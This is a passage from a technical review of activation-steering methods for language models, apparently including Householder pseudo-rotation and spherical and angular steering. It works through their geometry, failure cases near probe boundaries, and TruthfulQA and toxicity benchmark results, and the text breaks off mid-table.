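The edited activation is a weighted sum of a and u, which is 0.565a + 1.231u in the example. Both coefficients depend nonlinearly on the activation through γ₁ and γ₂, but u is the same for every input.

As long as γ₁ is less than 90° + γ₂/2, the coefficient of a is positive, and HPR gives exactly the same result as adding αu and rescaling to the original norm, with

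α = ‖a‖ sin γ₁ / cos(γ₁ − γ₂/2).

In the example, α is about 2.18. Adding 2.18u to (−0.6, 0.8) gives (1.58, 0.8), and dividing the result by its length, 1.77, gives (0.892, 0.452) again. HPR is therefore a steering vector with a gate, a learned strength for each activation, and a correction for length.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar description by treating activations as points on a sphere. It shows that HPR initially moves an activation on the unwanted side in the direction that raises the probe's score fastest without changing the norm. The network therefore determines only how far the activation moves, since the probe sets the direction.

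HPR's angle γ₁ is never negative, so every edit turns the activation towards u. A learned angle is a reasonable remedy when one strength doesn't suit every input. But when some inputs need a push in the opposite direction, as on the questions where Braun's steering vectors backfired, HPR can at best leave their activations unchanged. CLAS can reverse its push because its strength is affine in the activation.

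Rotating an activation also changes its components in other directions. *Exploring Oversmoothing with Householder Matrices* (2026) proves that a reflection reverses one direction and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. The rotation instead multiplies all the perpendicular components by cos(γ₁ − γ₂/2)/cos(γ₂/2), which reduces the second coordinate in the example from 0.8 to 0.452. For an activation close to the boundary, this factor is approximately cos γ₁, so a 60° rotation halves the components unrelated to the probe, and a 120° rotation also reverses their sign. The norm stays the same in every case, so a stable norm is weak evidence that an edit has few side effects.

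### If the wanted activation lies outside the plane

HPR rotates each activation a within the plane containing a and its reflection Ha, which is also the plane of a and θ. Pham and Nguyen assume that the desired activation lies in this plane. If it does, and the network predicts the angle correctly, the edited activation has exactly the right direction.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, the assumption can hold only approximately. Let γ be the true angle between an unwanted activation and its partner. Starting from a₋, let t be the perpendicular unit direction in which HPR turns it and w the perpendicular unit direction that leads to a₊. The cosine between the edited activation and its partner is then

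cos γ₁ cos γ + k sin γ₁ sin γ, where k = t·w.

When k is 1, the assumption holds, and setting γ₁ = γ gives a cosine of 1. When k is zero and γ is 60°, the same setting lowers the cosine from 0.5 to 0.25, so turning the activation by γ moves it further from its partner. At this γ, the edit brings the two closer only if k is above one third.

The angle the network learns to predict is also too large whenever k is between 0 and 1 and γ is less than 90°. The best angle, γ₁, satisfies tan γ₁ = k tan γ. In Braun's most steerable datasets, the typical pair difference pointed about 60° away from the average difference, which suggests k = 0.5 as a rough guide. With that k and γ = 60°, the best turn is about 41°, which gives a cosine of 0.66, compared with 0.63 for the full 60°.

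The edit doesn't strictly need to bring an activation close to its particular partner, since much of the difference within a pair may have nothing to do with the behaviour. Pham and Nguyen take HPR's benchmark scores as confirmation of the shared plane. The scores show that the edit is useful, but measuring k on held-out pairs would test the shared plane directly. If k is small, an engineer could train the network on k-adjusted angles or tune a single factor that shrinks all its predictions.

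### Reflecting the four points

The earlier four-point example shows what a reflection can do and where the gate fails. The wanted activations were (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the unwanted ones were (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Reflecting across the horizontal axis changes the sign of the second coordinate, which sends (1, −1) to (1, 1) and (−1, 1) to (−1, −1). A single reflection therefore corrects both unwanted points, which no translation can do.

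However, the same reflection sends the wanted points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which are unwanted. The edit needs a gate that opens only for the unwanted points. A linear probe can't provide one, because any boundary through the origin that avoids the four points leaves one wanted and one unwanted point on each side. With θ = (0, 1), for instance, the gate opens for (1, −1) and (−1, −1). The reflection turns the first into a wanted point and the second into an unwanted one, so two of the four points are wanted, as before.

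HPR's angle network can improve on this because it is nonlinear and receives the whole activation. It could output 90° for (1, −1) and nearly zero for (−1, −1), which corrects the first point without making the second wrong. The remaining unwanted point, (−1, 1), is on the side where the gate stays closed, and the angle network cannot open it. So HPR can get at most three points right in this example.

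Training probably wouldn't find even this solution. If all four points count equally, θ and −θ have the same probe loss. The loss is convex, so its minimum is at θ = 0, where the mirror has no normal and H is undefined. With real data, θ would be short and arbitrary, like the difference in means, but this wouldn't be visible in H, which depends only on the direction of θ.

Replacing the linear gate with a nonlinear classifier solves the example. The rotation formula turns an activation towards its mirror image from either side, so with the mirror on the horizontal axis and γ₁ = 90°, the formula corrects both unwanted points. The engineer needs a separate way to choose the mirror, because the probe no longer supplies it. CLAS handles all four points without a gate.

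### Errors in the normal

If the learned normal u′ differs from the correct normal u by an angle ε, the vector it produces is the correct reflection rotated by 2ε within the plane of u and u′. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026), an analysis of a sequence model, works through the underlying identity, which is that two reflections whose normals are θ/2 apart combine into a rotation by θ.

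In the running example, tilting the normal by 10° towards the second axis moves the reflected activation from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.290, 0.957), a turn of 20°. Tilting the normal by 20° gives (−0.055, 0.998), which is on the unwanted side of the correct boundary.

Such a large effect requires the activation to have a substantial component along the error. Write u′ = cos ε · u + sin ε · e, where e is a unit vector perpendicular to u. After the mistaken reflection, the score along the true normal is

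−(u·a) cos 2ε − (e·a) sin 2ε.

A small ε has little effect when e·a is zero, but it is enough to undo the correction when e·a is positive and much larger than |u·a|, as can happen for activations near the boundary.

HPR's rotation step removes part of the problem because the network predicts γ₁ without using the mirror, so the reflection determines only the plane and direction of the turn. An error within the plane of a and u doesn't change the final result, provided the gate still opens. An error perpendicular to that plane tilts the plane by an angle δ, where tan δ = tan ε / cos(γ₂/2). For most activations δ is about ε, but it grows for activations that point almost directly away from θ. The doubling applies in full when an engineer uses the reflection alone.

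High probe accuracy doesn't guarantee a small ε. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared truthfulness probes from different domains in a space of 8,192 dimensions, where the data effectively varied along fewer than 100. Weights along directions with almost no variation can't affect classification, so they can take nearly arbitrary values. They do affect an edit, because it moves the activation along every component of u. The ordinary cosine similarity between two probes accounted for 56% of the variation in how well a probe worked in another domain, while a similarity that weighted directions by the variance of the data accounted for 98%.

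Even a perfectly estimated probe may give a poor steering direction. Suppose two groups differ in their means by (2, 0.2), and the variance within each group is 4 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second. The second coordinate separates the groups more cleanly, so the best linear classifier relies on it almost entirely. Its normal is proportional to (0.5, 20), about 83 degrees away from the difference in means. Turning activations towards this normal mostly changes the second coordinate, which has a standard deviation of only 0.1 within each group.

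Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this gap in three language models. They tested a series of directions for both detection and steering, ranging from that of a classifier that adjusts for variance, like the one above, to the difference in means. They set the steering strength for each direction so that the model's predictions on neutral sentences changed by the same amount. Steering favoured directions closer to the difference in means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and behaviour (truthfulness or positive sentiment). The result also held for a rotation in the four cases where it could change the neutral predictions by the chosen amount. However, these directions came from a formula, and Sadeghi and Becker caution that a trained probe may settle on a different direction.

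*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares trained logistic probes with the difference in means on one Llama model with 8 billion parameters. For deception and awareness of high stakes, the probes were better at detecting the behaviour and the difference in means was better at steering it. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false claim, the pattern reversed. Bajwa and Poesio attribute this difference partly to the data. They steered by adding vectors to the activations, so the result may not carry over to HPR.

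These studies suggest that using one vector as both gate and steering direction is risky. A simple variant keeps θ for the gate and replaces u in the rotation with the normalised difference in means. Both vectors come from the same stored activations, so comparing the two versions on a validation set takes little extra work. With this variant, however, a turn larger than γ₂/2 no longer guarantees that the activation crosses the probe's boundary.

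### Trouble near the boundary and along the normal

The original rotation formula divides by sin γ₂, which is close to zero in two situations. The first is when a lies near the boundary and almost coincides with its reflection. This may be the usual case, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a vector's component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of its length. If an activation's component along θ is that small, γ₂ ≈ 1.8° and cos γ₂ ≈ 0.9995. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in language models, rounds this cosine to 1, so the computed γ₂ is zero and the formula divides by zero.

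Writing the edit with u avoids this failure. That version has cos(γ₂/2) in the denominator, which is close to 1 near the boundary and can be computed as √(1 − (u·a)²/‖a‖²). On the boundary, the edit becomes cos γ₁ · a + ‖a‖ sin γ₁ · u, a well-defined rotation. Reflection alone may have done so little in Pham and Nguyen's tests because, with a component of 1/64, it moves an activation by only 3% of its length.

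In the second situation, a points almost directly away from θ, and rewriting the formula doesn't help. Many planes contain both vectors when they are exactly opposite, so when they are nearly opposite, a tiny perpendicular component determines which way the activation turns. For θ = (1, 0), a 90° turn toward θ sends (−1, 0.01) to about (0.01, 1) and (−1, −0.01) to about (0.01, −1). Such activations should be rare in high dimensions, but an implementation needs a rule for them, such as leaving them unchanged.

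The gate causes a separate problem at the boundary. A gated reflection is continuous there, because an activation on the mirror is its own reflection. HPR's learned angle breaks this continuity. As a approaches the boundary from the unwanted side, the edit still turns it by γ₁, while an activation just across the boundary stays where it is. The size of the jump is

2‖a‖ sin(γ₁/2).

With θ = (1, 0) and γ₁ = 100°, the activation (−0.001, 1) moves to about (0.985, −0.173), but (0.001, 1) doesn't move. The first activation moves by about 1.5 times its norm, so a slight change in wording or rounding could switch a large edit on or off.

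The angle network reduces the jump but doesn't remove it. Because the network is trained with a squared-error loss, its best prediction at a given activation is the probability that the activation is unwanted, multiplied by the average angle for unwanted activations at that point. Where wanted and unwanted activations are equally common, it predicts half that average. If the average is 100°, the prediction is 50° and the jump is still 0.85 times the activation's norm.

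The jump disappears only if γ₁ goes to zero at the boundary. An engineer can multiply γ₁ by a factor that goes to zero as |u·a| does, but unwanted activations near the boundary then barely move. Every continuous edit that leaves the wanted side unchanged has this limitation. Whether to keep the jump depends on how many activations lie near the boundary, which the engineer can check by plotting u·a/‖a‖ for held-out wanted and unwanted examples.

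## What the Householder experiments found

Pham and Nguyen presented HPR at EMNLP in November 2024. In their main test, HPR raised Llama 2's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 30% to 52%, while the best alternative reached 34%. On Mistral, the gain was three questions out of about 400. When Llama 2 wrote its own answers, the improvement shrank to four points.

### The main test

The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. Pham and Nguyen used about 368 questions (45%) for training, 41 (5%) for validation and 409 (50%) for testing. They edited three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama2-7B-Chat, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

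Pham and Nguyen trained the probes and the four-layer angle networks for five epochs, or passes through the data, in batches of 16. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 5 × 10⁻⁴, with a warm-up followed by a gradual decrease. HPR edited five layers. Of these settings, they varied only the number of edited layers.

In the multiple-choice test, the evaluation software computes the log-probability the model assigns to each listed answer and takes the highest as the model's choice. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, with standard errors, when exactly one listed answer is right. ITI (Inference-Time Intervention) adds fixed difference-in-means vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. Its released code supported only the Llama models. "Diff" is a network that predicts an unconstrained displacement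 of the activation.

| Method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 29.58 ± 2.26 | 36.43 ± 2.38 | 54.28 ± 2.47 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 29.10 ± 2.25 | 38.63 ± 2.41 | 54.77 ± 2.46 |
| ITI | 33.74 ± 2.34 | 39.85 ± 2.42 | – |
| Diff | 33.74 ± 2.47 | 29.34 ± 2.25 | 50.61 ± 2.48 |
| HPR, reflection only | 30.07 ± 2.27 | 35.94 ± 2.38 | 53.79 ± 2.47 |
| HPR | 51.83 ± 2.47 | 52.32 ± 2.47 | 55.01 ± 2.46 |

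The gains on the two Llama models are far too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions. On Mistral, HPR raised the number of correct answers from 222 to 225, which is well within the margin of error. But Mistral improved from 67.45% to 72.14% on a second measure, the share of probability assigned to correct answers when a question has several.

Nearly all the standard errors equal √(p(1 − p)/409), where p is the accuracy, so they appear to measure only the uncertainty from testing on 409 questions. They don't show how much the result would change if someone retrained HPR from a different random start.

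### Bias, ethics and toxicity

Pham and Nguyen also trained and tested HPR on three other multiple-choice datasets: BBQ, about social bias; Simple Ethical Questions; and Toxigen, about toxic statements. Accuracy rose in all nine cases.

| Model | BBQ | Simple Ethical Questions | Toxigen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 33.27 → 38.38 | 21.74 → 60.87 | 51.38 → 52.34 |
| Llama 3 | 60.44 → 67.10 | 47.83 → 52.17 | 45.32 → 46.81 |
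| Mistral | 61.62 → 73.24 | 69.57 → 86.96 | 55.00 → 61.60 |

The ethics gains probably come from a test set of only 23 questions, since every score in that column is a multiple of 1/23. If so, Llama 3 improved by one question, from 11 to 12, and Llama 2 by nine. The Toxigen scores fit a test set of 940 items, which would give each score a standard error of about 1.6 points, more than the gain on either Llama model.

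Pham and Nguyen reported no standard errors for these datasets and did not test any competing methods on them. The BBQ result is the most convincing of the three, but a fixed vector might have done just as well.

### What the two controls show

The first control removed the angle network and kept the gate and the reflection. On Llama 2, this version answered 123 questions correctly, compared with 121 for the unedited model. On each of the other models, it answered two fewer correctly than the unedited model. Pham and Nguyen conclude that moving an activation to the wanted side isn't enough and that the angle also needs adjusting.

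However, removing the network not only stops the turn from depending on a learned prediction but also makes it much smaller near the mirror. A better control would turn every unwanted activation by the same large angle, such as the average angle in the training data. If that worked as well as HPR, the network would be unnecessary.

Diff, the second control, tests whether a more flexible edit does better. Its network takes an activation a, predicts the displacement a₊ − a to the wanted partner, and adds that prediction to a. It can push in any direction, whereas HPR can only turn activations towards the probe's normal. Yet Diff only matched ITI on Llama 2, and it fell below the unedited model on Llama 3 and Mistral. (On the measure with several correct answers, it improved all three models, by 1 to 6 points.)

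Flexibility alone didn't produce HPR's gains. One likely reason Diff did worse is that an activation doesn't determine its partner. A network that minimises squared error then predicts the average of the possible partners, which is shorter than a typical one. For example, two vectors of length 1 that point 60 degrees apart have an average of length 0.87. Diff also has to learn thousands of output coordinates from a few hundred questions, while HPR's network learns one angle. And Diff has no gate, so its errors also disturb activations that were already desirable. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of HPR's rotation, gate and smaller output.

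### Answers that changed in both directions

An accuracy score doesn't show how many right answers an edit turns wrong. Pham and Nguyen reported these changes for Llama 2 as percentages, which are converted to counts here. The unedited model had 288 wrong answers and 121 right ones.

| Edit | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITI, strength 15 | 26 | 9 | 33.74% |
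| ITI, strength 200 | 58 | 82 | 23.72% |
| HPR | 118 | 27 | 51.83% |

HPR corrected 41% of the wrong answers and made 22% of the right ones wrong. The net gain was 91 questions, or 22.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.7 points after accounting for both versions answering the same questions. HPR made about four corrections for each new error. ITI at strength 15, the value its creators recommend, made about three but changed far fewer answers.

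Pham and Nguyen report these changes at only two strengths, one mild and one destructive, so ITI's best strength on Llama 2 could lie in between. They take the failure at strength 200 as evidence that tuning cannot make a fixed vector work, but two strengths are too few to support that conclusion.

They also attribute the damage to the change in norm. But raising the strength from 15 to 200 changes an activation's direction as well as its length, so the comparison doesn't show which change did the harm. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two effects in seven language models. They found that models represent concepts mainly through direction, which supports rotating activations, but that the norm still matters for the stability of steering.

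### Fluency and speed

To check fluency, Pham and Nguyen measured the edited models' perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

| Edit | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.71 | 11.95 |
| ITI, strength 15 | 14.20 | 17.05 |
| ITI, strength 50 | 133.74 | 4,303.46 |
| HPR | 13.72 | 11.96 |

At strength 50, ITI ruins both models. Even at strength 15, it raises Llama 3's perplexity by 43%, so a strength that suits one model can be too high for another.

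HPR raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 0.1% or less. This is almost suspiciously low, because large rotations at five layers should disturb predictions at least a little. The simplest explanation is that HPR hardly edits this text, because the gate stays closed or the predicted angle is close to zero. If so, the test shows that the edit is selective, which is valuable, but it provides little evidence about fluency when HPR does act. ITI has no gate and edits every token, so a fairer comparison would add a gate to ITI.

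Sadeghi and Becker had the same problem in their rotation tests. For positive sentiment, their gate stayed mostly closed on two of the models, and the rotation couldn't change neutral predictions by the amount the comparison required. They warn that some of their rotation results mix the effects of the gate and the geometry, and they didn't run an ungated version.

HPR slowed the model moderately. Llama 2 processed 1.98 samples per second with five edited layers, 15% fewer than the 2.33 it processed unedited. The slowdown was 6% with one edited layer and 26% with ten. ITI slowed the model by 12%. LoRA was slowest, at 1.30 samples per second, but engineers can avoid that slowdown by merging LoRA's changes into the model's weights before running it.

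### Why written answers improved so much less

Pham and Nguyen also had the two Llama models write their own answers to the test questions. They scored these with BLEU, which measures the overlap of short word sequences, and counted an answer as right if it was closer to a correct reference answer than to an incorrect one.

| Edit | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.39% | 43.28% |
| ITI, strength 15 | 41.56% | 41.32% |
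| ITI, strength 50 | 34.96% | 41.08% |
| HPR | 42.30% | 44.74% |

HPR gained 3.9 points over the unedited model on Llama 2, compared with 22.2 in the multiple-choice test, and led ITI by three answers. Each score has a sampling error of about 2.4 points, so even the 3.9-point gain is uncertain. On Llama 3, HPR gained 1.5 points, compared with 15.9 in the multiple-choice test.

Part of the gap may come from BLEU, which scores word overlap and is therefore a crude measure of truth. "Yes, they did" and "No, they did not" have opposite meanings but share the words "they did", so a real improvement in truthfulness could leave the score almost unchanged.

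The gate could also explain the result, though Pham and Nguyen didn't test this. They trained the probe on the tokens of true and false answers that followed a question, and the multiple-choice test presents answers in the same form. If the gate opens mainly on the tokens of false answers, the rotation would disrupt the model's predictions there, lowering the probability of the false answer with little effect on the true one.

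For example, a false answer might have a log-probability of −10 and the true one −12, so the unedited model picks the false one. If the edit lowers the log-probability of each of the false answer's eight tokens by 0.3, its total falls to −12.4 and the edited model picks the true one, even though it is no more likely to produce the true answer than before. In effect, the rotation has lowered the score of an answer that the probe identified as false.

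This wouldn't help as much when the model writes freely, because there are no finished false answers to penalise. The first word of an answer depends on the activation at the end of the prompt, but Pham and Nguyen trained HPR only on activations from answer tokens. By the time the gate can detect a false answer, the model may already have written part of it.

HPR's final scores fit this account. The three models started between 30% and 54% in single-answer accuracy and finished between 52% and 55%. On the measure with several correct answers, they started between 43% and 67% and finished between 71% and 72%. If the probe mostly determines the ranking, models with equally good probes should end up with similar scores, and Mistral should gain little because its own ranking was already about as good. However, the scores would also converge if all three models held similar knowledge and HPR made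 their answers reflect it.

A related method shows a similar gap without relying on BLEU. *Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) rotates activations towards the difference in means and uses a gate, but trains no networks. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it raised single-answer accuracy from 34.15% to 49.95%, but the share of written answers that a judge model rated truthful barely changed, from 82.32% to 82.05%. The overall score for written answers still rose, from 48.24 to 54.63, because more of them were informative. On a Qwen model, the share of truthful answers rose by about four points.

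Three experiments could test the gate explanation directly:

1. Measure the log-probabilities of true and false answers separately, before and after editing. The explanation predicts a large fall for false answers and little change for true ones.
2. Keep the gate, but turn the activations by the same angle in a random direction. If accuracy rises about as much, the direction of the rotation isn't responsible for the gain.
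3. Rank the answers by the probe's score alone. If this matches HPR's accuracy, an engineer who needs to choose among given answers can use the probe and skip the edit.

### Later tests of HPR

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) report the main independent test of HPR in *ODESteer*. They ran the released HPR code on four models without chat training, at one layer per model. For the models other than Qwen, they chose the layer where adding the difference in means worked best. They don't describe how they chose the layer for Qwen. They used judge models to score written answers to TruthfulQA, and multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones.

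| Model | Unedited | Difference in means | HPR | ODESteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 29.0 | 35.0 | 36.0 | 42.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 45.9 | 50.4 | 59.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 51.7 | 57.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.9 | 67.9 | 65.6 | 70.7 |

HPR's gains of 7 to 12 points on the first three models are the best evidence that it does more than rerank given answers. On Llama 3.1, the share of truthful answers alone rose from 46.2% to 60.7%. The gate explanation can therefore account for only part of HPR's effect. But HPR did not help on Qwen, and it trailed ODESteer on every model. Steering one layer may also be too little for HPR, since Pham and Nguyen steered five.

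The same experiments found a loss of fluency that did not appear in the Wikipedia test. HPR reduced toxicity on all four models when they continued toxic prompts, for example from 0.215 to 0.127 on Mistral. But the perplexity of the resulting text, as measured by another model, rose from 18.5 to 36.3 on Mistral and from 16.0 to 83.5 on Falcon. On Llama 3.1 it rose only from 19.1 to 21.2. The two tests would be expected to differ in this way if HPR leaves ordinary text alone but disturbs the text it edits. With one edited layer, HPR generated text at most 1.4% more slowly than the unedited model.

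HPR's lead over the difference in means may depend on how well Zhao and colleagues tuned the simpler method. Dalili and colleagues followed the same protocol but did not test HPR. Their difference-in-means vector scored 63.2 on Mistral and 61.0 on Llama 3.1, above HPR's 50.4 and 57.0 in the earlier test, even though their unedited models scored slightly lower. Zhao and colleagues report searching over strengths for two other fixed-vector methods but not for this one, so they may not have tuned it, which could explain the difference.

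None of these papers repeats the multiple-choice test that made HPR look strong. You et al. describe HPR but don't run it. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) states that HPR significantly outperforms other methods at reducing hallucination, which is too broad given the result on Mistral. *Beyond Linear Activation Steering* (Nguyen and Le, 2026) reports that INNSteer, which steers in a learned transformed space, beats other nonlinear methods, but its summary of the results doesn't mention HPR specifically.

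### What remains untested

Pham and Nguyen reported no repeated training runs with different random seeds, and they didn't vary the learning rate or the size of the angle network. Zhao and colleagues describe methods based on neural networks, including HPR, as sensitive to hyperparameters, but they tested only ODESteer's sensitivity. An engineer who gets poor results from HPR therefore can't tell from either paper whether the method is unsuitable or the settings are wrong.

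Pham and Nguyen also tested only in English and only on models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained and tested HPR on the same benchmark each time, so a probe could have learned how TruthfulQA phrases its true answers rather than something general about truth. Training on TruthfulQA and testing on another set of factual questions would check this.

The Householder experiments also did not measure general knowledge after steering. *LinEAS* (2025), which introduces another learned edit, reports a fuller test on TruthfulQA. It averages results over five random seeds, compares training on 32 examples with training on 1,024, and checks MMLU scores for signs of overfitting.

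## Choosing a rotation: plane, angle and length

HPR takes its plane of rotation from a probe and its angle from a trained network. An engineer can instead choose both directly, which preserves the norm without training a network. The engineer can also consider whether the norm needs to be preserved.

### Turning part of an activation

Take two perpendicular unit vectors, b₁ and b₂, and let c₁ = b₁·a and c₂ = b₂·a. The part of the activation that lies in their plane is p = c₁b₁ + c₂b₂. A rotation by an angle φ turns p and leaves the rest, a − p, unchanged:

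f(a) = a − p + (c₁ cos φ − c₂ sin φ)b₁ + (c₁ sin φ + c₂ cos φ)b₂.

If b₁ and b₂ are the first two coordinate axes, a 90° turn sends (3, 4, 12) to (−4, 3, 12), and the norm stays 13.

Two methods can both rotate by 60° and make edits of very different sizes, because the size also depends on how much of the activation lies in the plane. Rotating by an angle φ moves the activation a distance of 2‖p‖ sin(φ/2), where p is the activation's projection onto the plane. In 4,096 dimensions, the projection onto a random plane typically has about 2% of the activation's length, so even a half-turn moves the activation by only about 4% of its norm. In HPR the plane contains the activation a, so p = a and a half-turn reverses the whole vector.

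### Reflections as building blocks

Any rotation in a plane can be made from two reflections whose normals are half the rotation angle apart. This identity also explains the doubling of errors in the normal described earlier. For example, a reflection with normal (1, 0) sends (x, y) to (−x, y), and a second reflection with its normal at 45° sends (−x, y) to (−y, x), which completes a quarter turn. In higher dimensions, the two reflections leave every vector perpendicular to both normals unchanged.

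Longer chains of reflections produce more complicated maps. An orthogonal map is a linear map that preserves every length, and Cartan proved that any orthogonal map in n dimensions can be built from at most n reflections. *On the Decomposition of Orthogonalities into Symmetries* (1950) works out the minimum number for a given map. Each reflection reverses only one direction, so a chain of k reflections leaves at least n − k independent directions unchanged, which sets a lower limit on the number needed.

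The number of reflections measures how expressive a family of norm-preserving linear maps is. In 4,096 dimensions, one reflection has 4,095 adjustable parameters, a plane rotation has 8,189, and a general orthogonal map has about 8.4 million, which is too many for a few hundred training pairs to determine.

Householder Reflection Adaptation, a fine-tuning method from 2024, applies such chains to weights by multiplying a frozen weight matrix W by a product H of several learned reflections. Since (WH)a = W(Ha), this has the same effect as applying H to every activation a that enters W, without a gate.

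Adding reflections doesn't remove the need for a gate. In the earlier four-point example, all four points have the same length, but only two wanted points have that length. An orthogonal map preserves length and never merges two points, so it cannot send all four to those two.

One practical advantage of a rotation over a single reflection is that its angle can be increased gradually from zero, so the angle can be used to control steering strength.

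### One plane for the whole model

*Angular Steering*, by Hieu Vu and Tan Nguyen, uses the same plane at every layer. The method records activations at two points per layer, just after the normalisation steps that precede attention and the MLP, and computes the difference in means at each point. The first axis, b₁, is the difference vector with the highest average cosine similarity to the others. The second axis is the first principal component of these vectors, the direction along which they vary most, with the part parallel to b₁ removed, so the plane captures how the behaviour's direction changes from layer to layer.

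Vu and Nguyen describe this choice as a heuristic. As a control, they tried rotating in planes made from two random directions, which had little or no effect on the target behaviour in five of six models.

They then specify where the activation should end up in the plane, not how far it should turn:

f(a) = a − p + ‖p‖(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂).

With θ = 0, this edit sends (3, 4, 12) to (5, 0, 12). It also sends (−4, 3, 12) to the same point, so it erases the original angle within the plane. Unlike a turn by a fixed angle, the edit is nonlinear, because (3, 4, 12) and (−3, −4, −12) sum to zero but their edited versions sum to (10, 0, 0).

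The angle θ sets the activation's final position in the plane, not the strength of the edit, so no value of θ leaves every activation unchanged. Rotation can't raise the component along b₁ above ‖p‖, whereas adding a steering vector can raise it without limit. The method partly compensates for this by editing every layer.

An adaptive version uses a gate to rotate only activations with a positive component along b₁. This suits removing the trait that b₁ represents. A gate for inducing the trait should instead select activations without a positive component, since these still lack the trait.

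Vu and Nguyen tested the method on two pairs of emotions. They steered a model's responses to general instructions in 10° steps, and a separate model scored the emotion in each response. The happiness score was low at 0°, rose gradually until 140°, and fell between 290° and 310°. The anger score was high from 0° to 50°, fell between 60° and 120°, and stayed low until 180° before rising again.

The happiness curve shows that the second axis matters. The angles θ and 360° − θ give the same component along b₁, so if only b₁ mattered, the rise and fall would mirror each other, but the rise took 140 degrees and the fall took 20. The experiment did not compare rotation with an ordinary steering vector, so it shows smooth control but does not show an advantage over adding a vector.

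An engineer also has to find the best angle by trial. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, presented at ICML in 2026, reports that engineers can use difference vectors to identify a relevant plane, but not to predict which sectors of it strengthen a concept and which suppress it. Steering results would therefore vary between inputs even when the direction is good.

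Vu and Nguyen checked the adaptive version for side effects by running six general benchmarks while steering refusals. Five of the six models stayed close to their unedited scores at every angle, but Qwen2.5-3B got worse between 160° and 280°. The test could miss smaller losses because each benchmark had only 100 questions, which gives a standard error of up to five points per score. Without the gate, two models with 3 billion parameters often wrote incoherent text, while the larger models stayed coherent. The adaptive version slowed generation by less than 4%.

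The choice of plane greatly affected fluency. When Vu and Nguyen used the plane of b₁ and the activation itself, perplexity on Qwen2.5-7B reached 33.5 at the worst angle, compared with 2.7 for the fixed plane and 2.6 for the unedited model. In the activation's own plane, setting θ to zero turns every activation into ‖a‖b₁, which preserves only its length. The comparison therefore uses the same angles for edits of different sizes, and a smaller turn in the activation's own plane might have done less harm.

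### Selecting layers

*Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) returns to turning activations by a fixed angle, using the rotation formula at the start of this section. Angular Steering's formula already preserves the norm, because a − p is perpendicular to the plane and the squared norm after the edit is therefore ‖a − p‖² + ‖p‖², which equals ‖a‖². Dang and Ngo replace it because they believe that it changes the norm. Their proof shows that the edited vector can differ from the original at θ = 0, from which they wrongly conclude that its length must differ too. The example above, from (3, 4, 12) to (5, 0, 12), is a counterexample, since both vectors have length 13.

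Their rule for choosing layers is more useful. At each layer, they project the average wanted activation and the average unwanted activation onto b₁, and edit the layer only if the projections have opposite signs.

This rule depends on where zero lies, so averages of −1 and 2 pass while averages of 3 and 6 fail, even though both pairs differ by 3. That is reasonable for a rotation, which pivots around the origin, but would make little sense for a steering vector. The rule also doesn't replace a gate for individual activations, because a half-turn that moves −1 to 1 also moves 2 to −2.

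### Turning part of the way to a target

Spherical Steering uses a different plane for each activation. You and colleagues scale the difference in means to length 1, call it μ, and turn the activation a fraction t of the way towards it. If θ is the angle between a and μ, the edit is

f(a) = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] a + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] ‖a‖μ.

This moves a along an arc, as HPR does, but the arc ends in the direction of μ instead of at the mirror image of a. For a = (−0.6, 0.8) and μ = (1, 0), θ is about 126.9°, and t = 0.5 gives (0.447, 0.894). At t = 1, the result is ‖a‖μ.

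The gate sets t from c, the cosine of θ. It first computes a score between −1 and 1 that is higher for activations pointing away from μ:

δ = −tanh(κc).

If δ is at or below a threshold β, then t = 0. Otherwise, t = α(δ − β)/(1 − β), where α is the largest fraction allowed. The formula comes from the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the bell curve for directions on a sphere. A larger value of the distribution's concentration parameter, κ, makes the gate respond more sharply.

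Because t starts from zero at the threshold, this edit avoids the jump that HPR's gate causes at the boundary. But t still rises steeply, and with κ = 20 and β = 0, an activation with a cosine of −0.05 already gets 76% of the maximum turn.

You et al. suggest fixing κ at 20 and tuning α and β. They argue that κ matters less because changing it never alters which of two activations counts as more unwanted. This is correct, but κ also determines how many activations the gate edits. With β = 0.3, the gate opens below a cosine of about −0.015 when κ = 20, and below −0.06 when κ = 5. Cosines with an arbitrary direction in 4,096 dimensions are typically around 0.016 in size, so the two settings could select very different shares of the tokens. It is therefore worth tuning β again after changing κ.

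The next table shows a sweep of α on the base Llama-3.1-8B model, at one layer with β = −0.05. "Rest kept" is the calculated factor by which the edit multiplies the part of the activation perpendicular to μ, for an activation with a cosine of −0.15 and κ = 20. The other columns are percentages on TruthfulQA.

| α | Rest kept | Multiple-choice accuracy | Truthful answers | Informative answers | Truthful × informative |
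|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1 | 27.05 | 37.85 | 95.76 | 36.24 |
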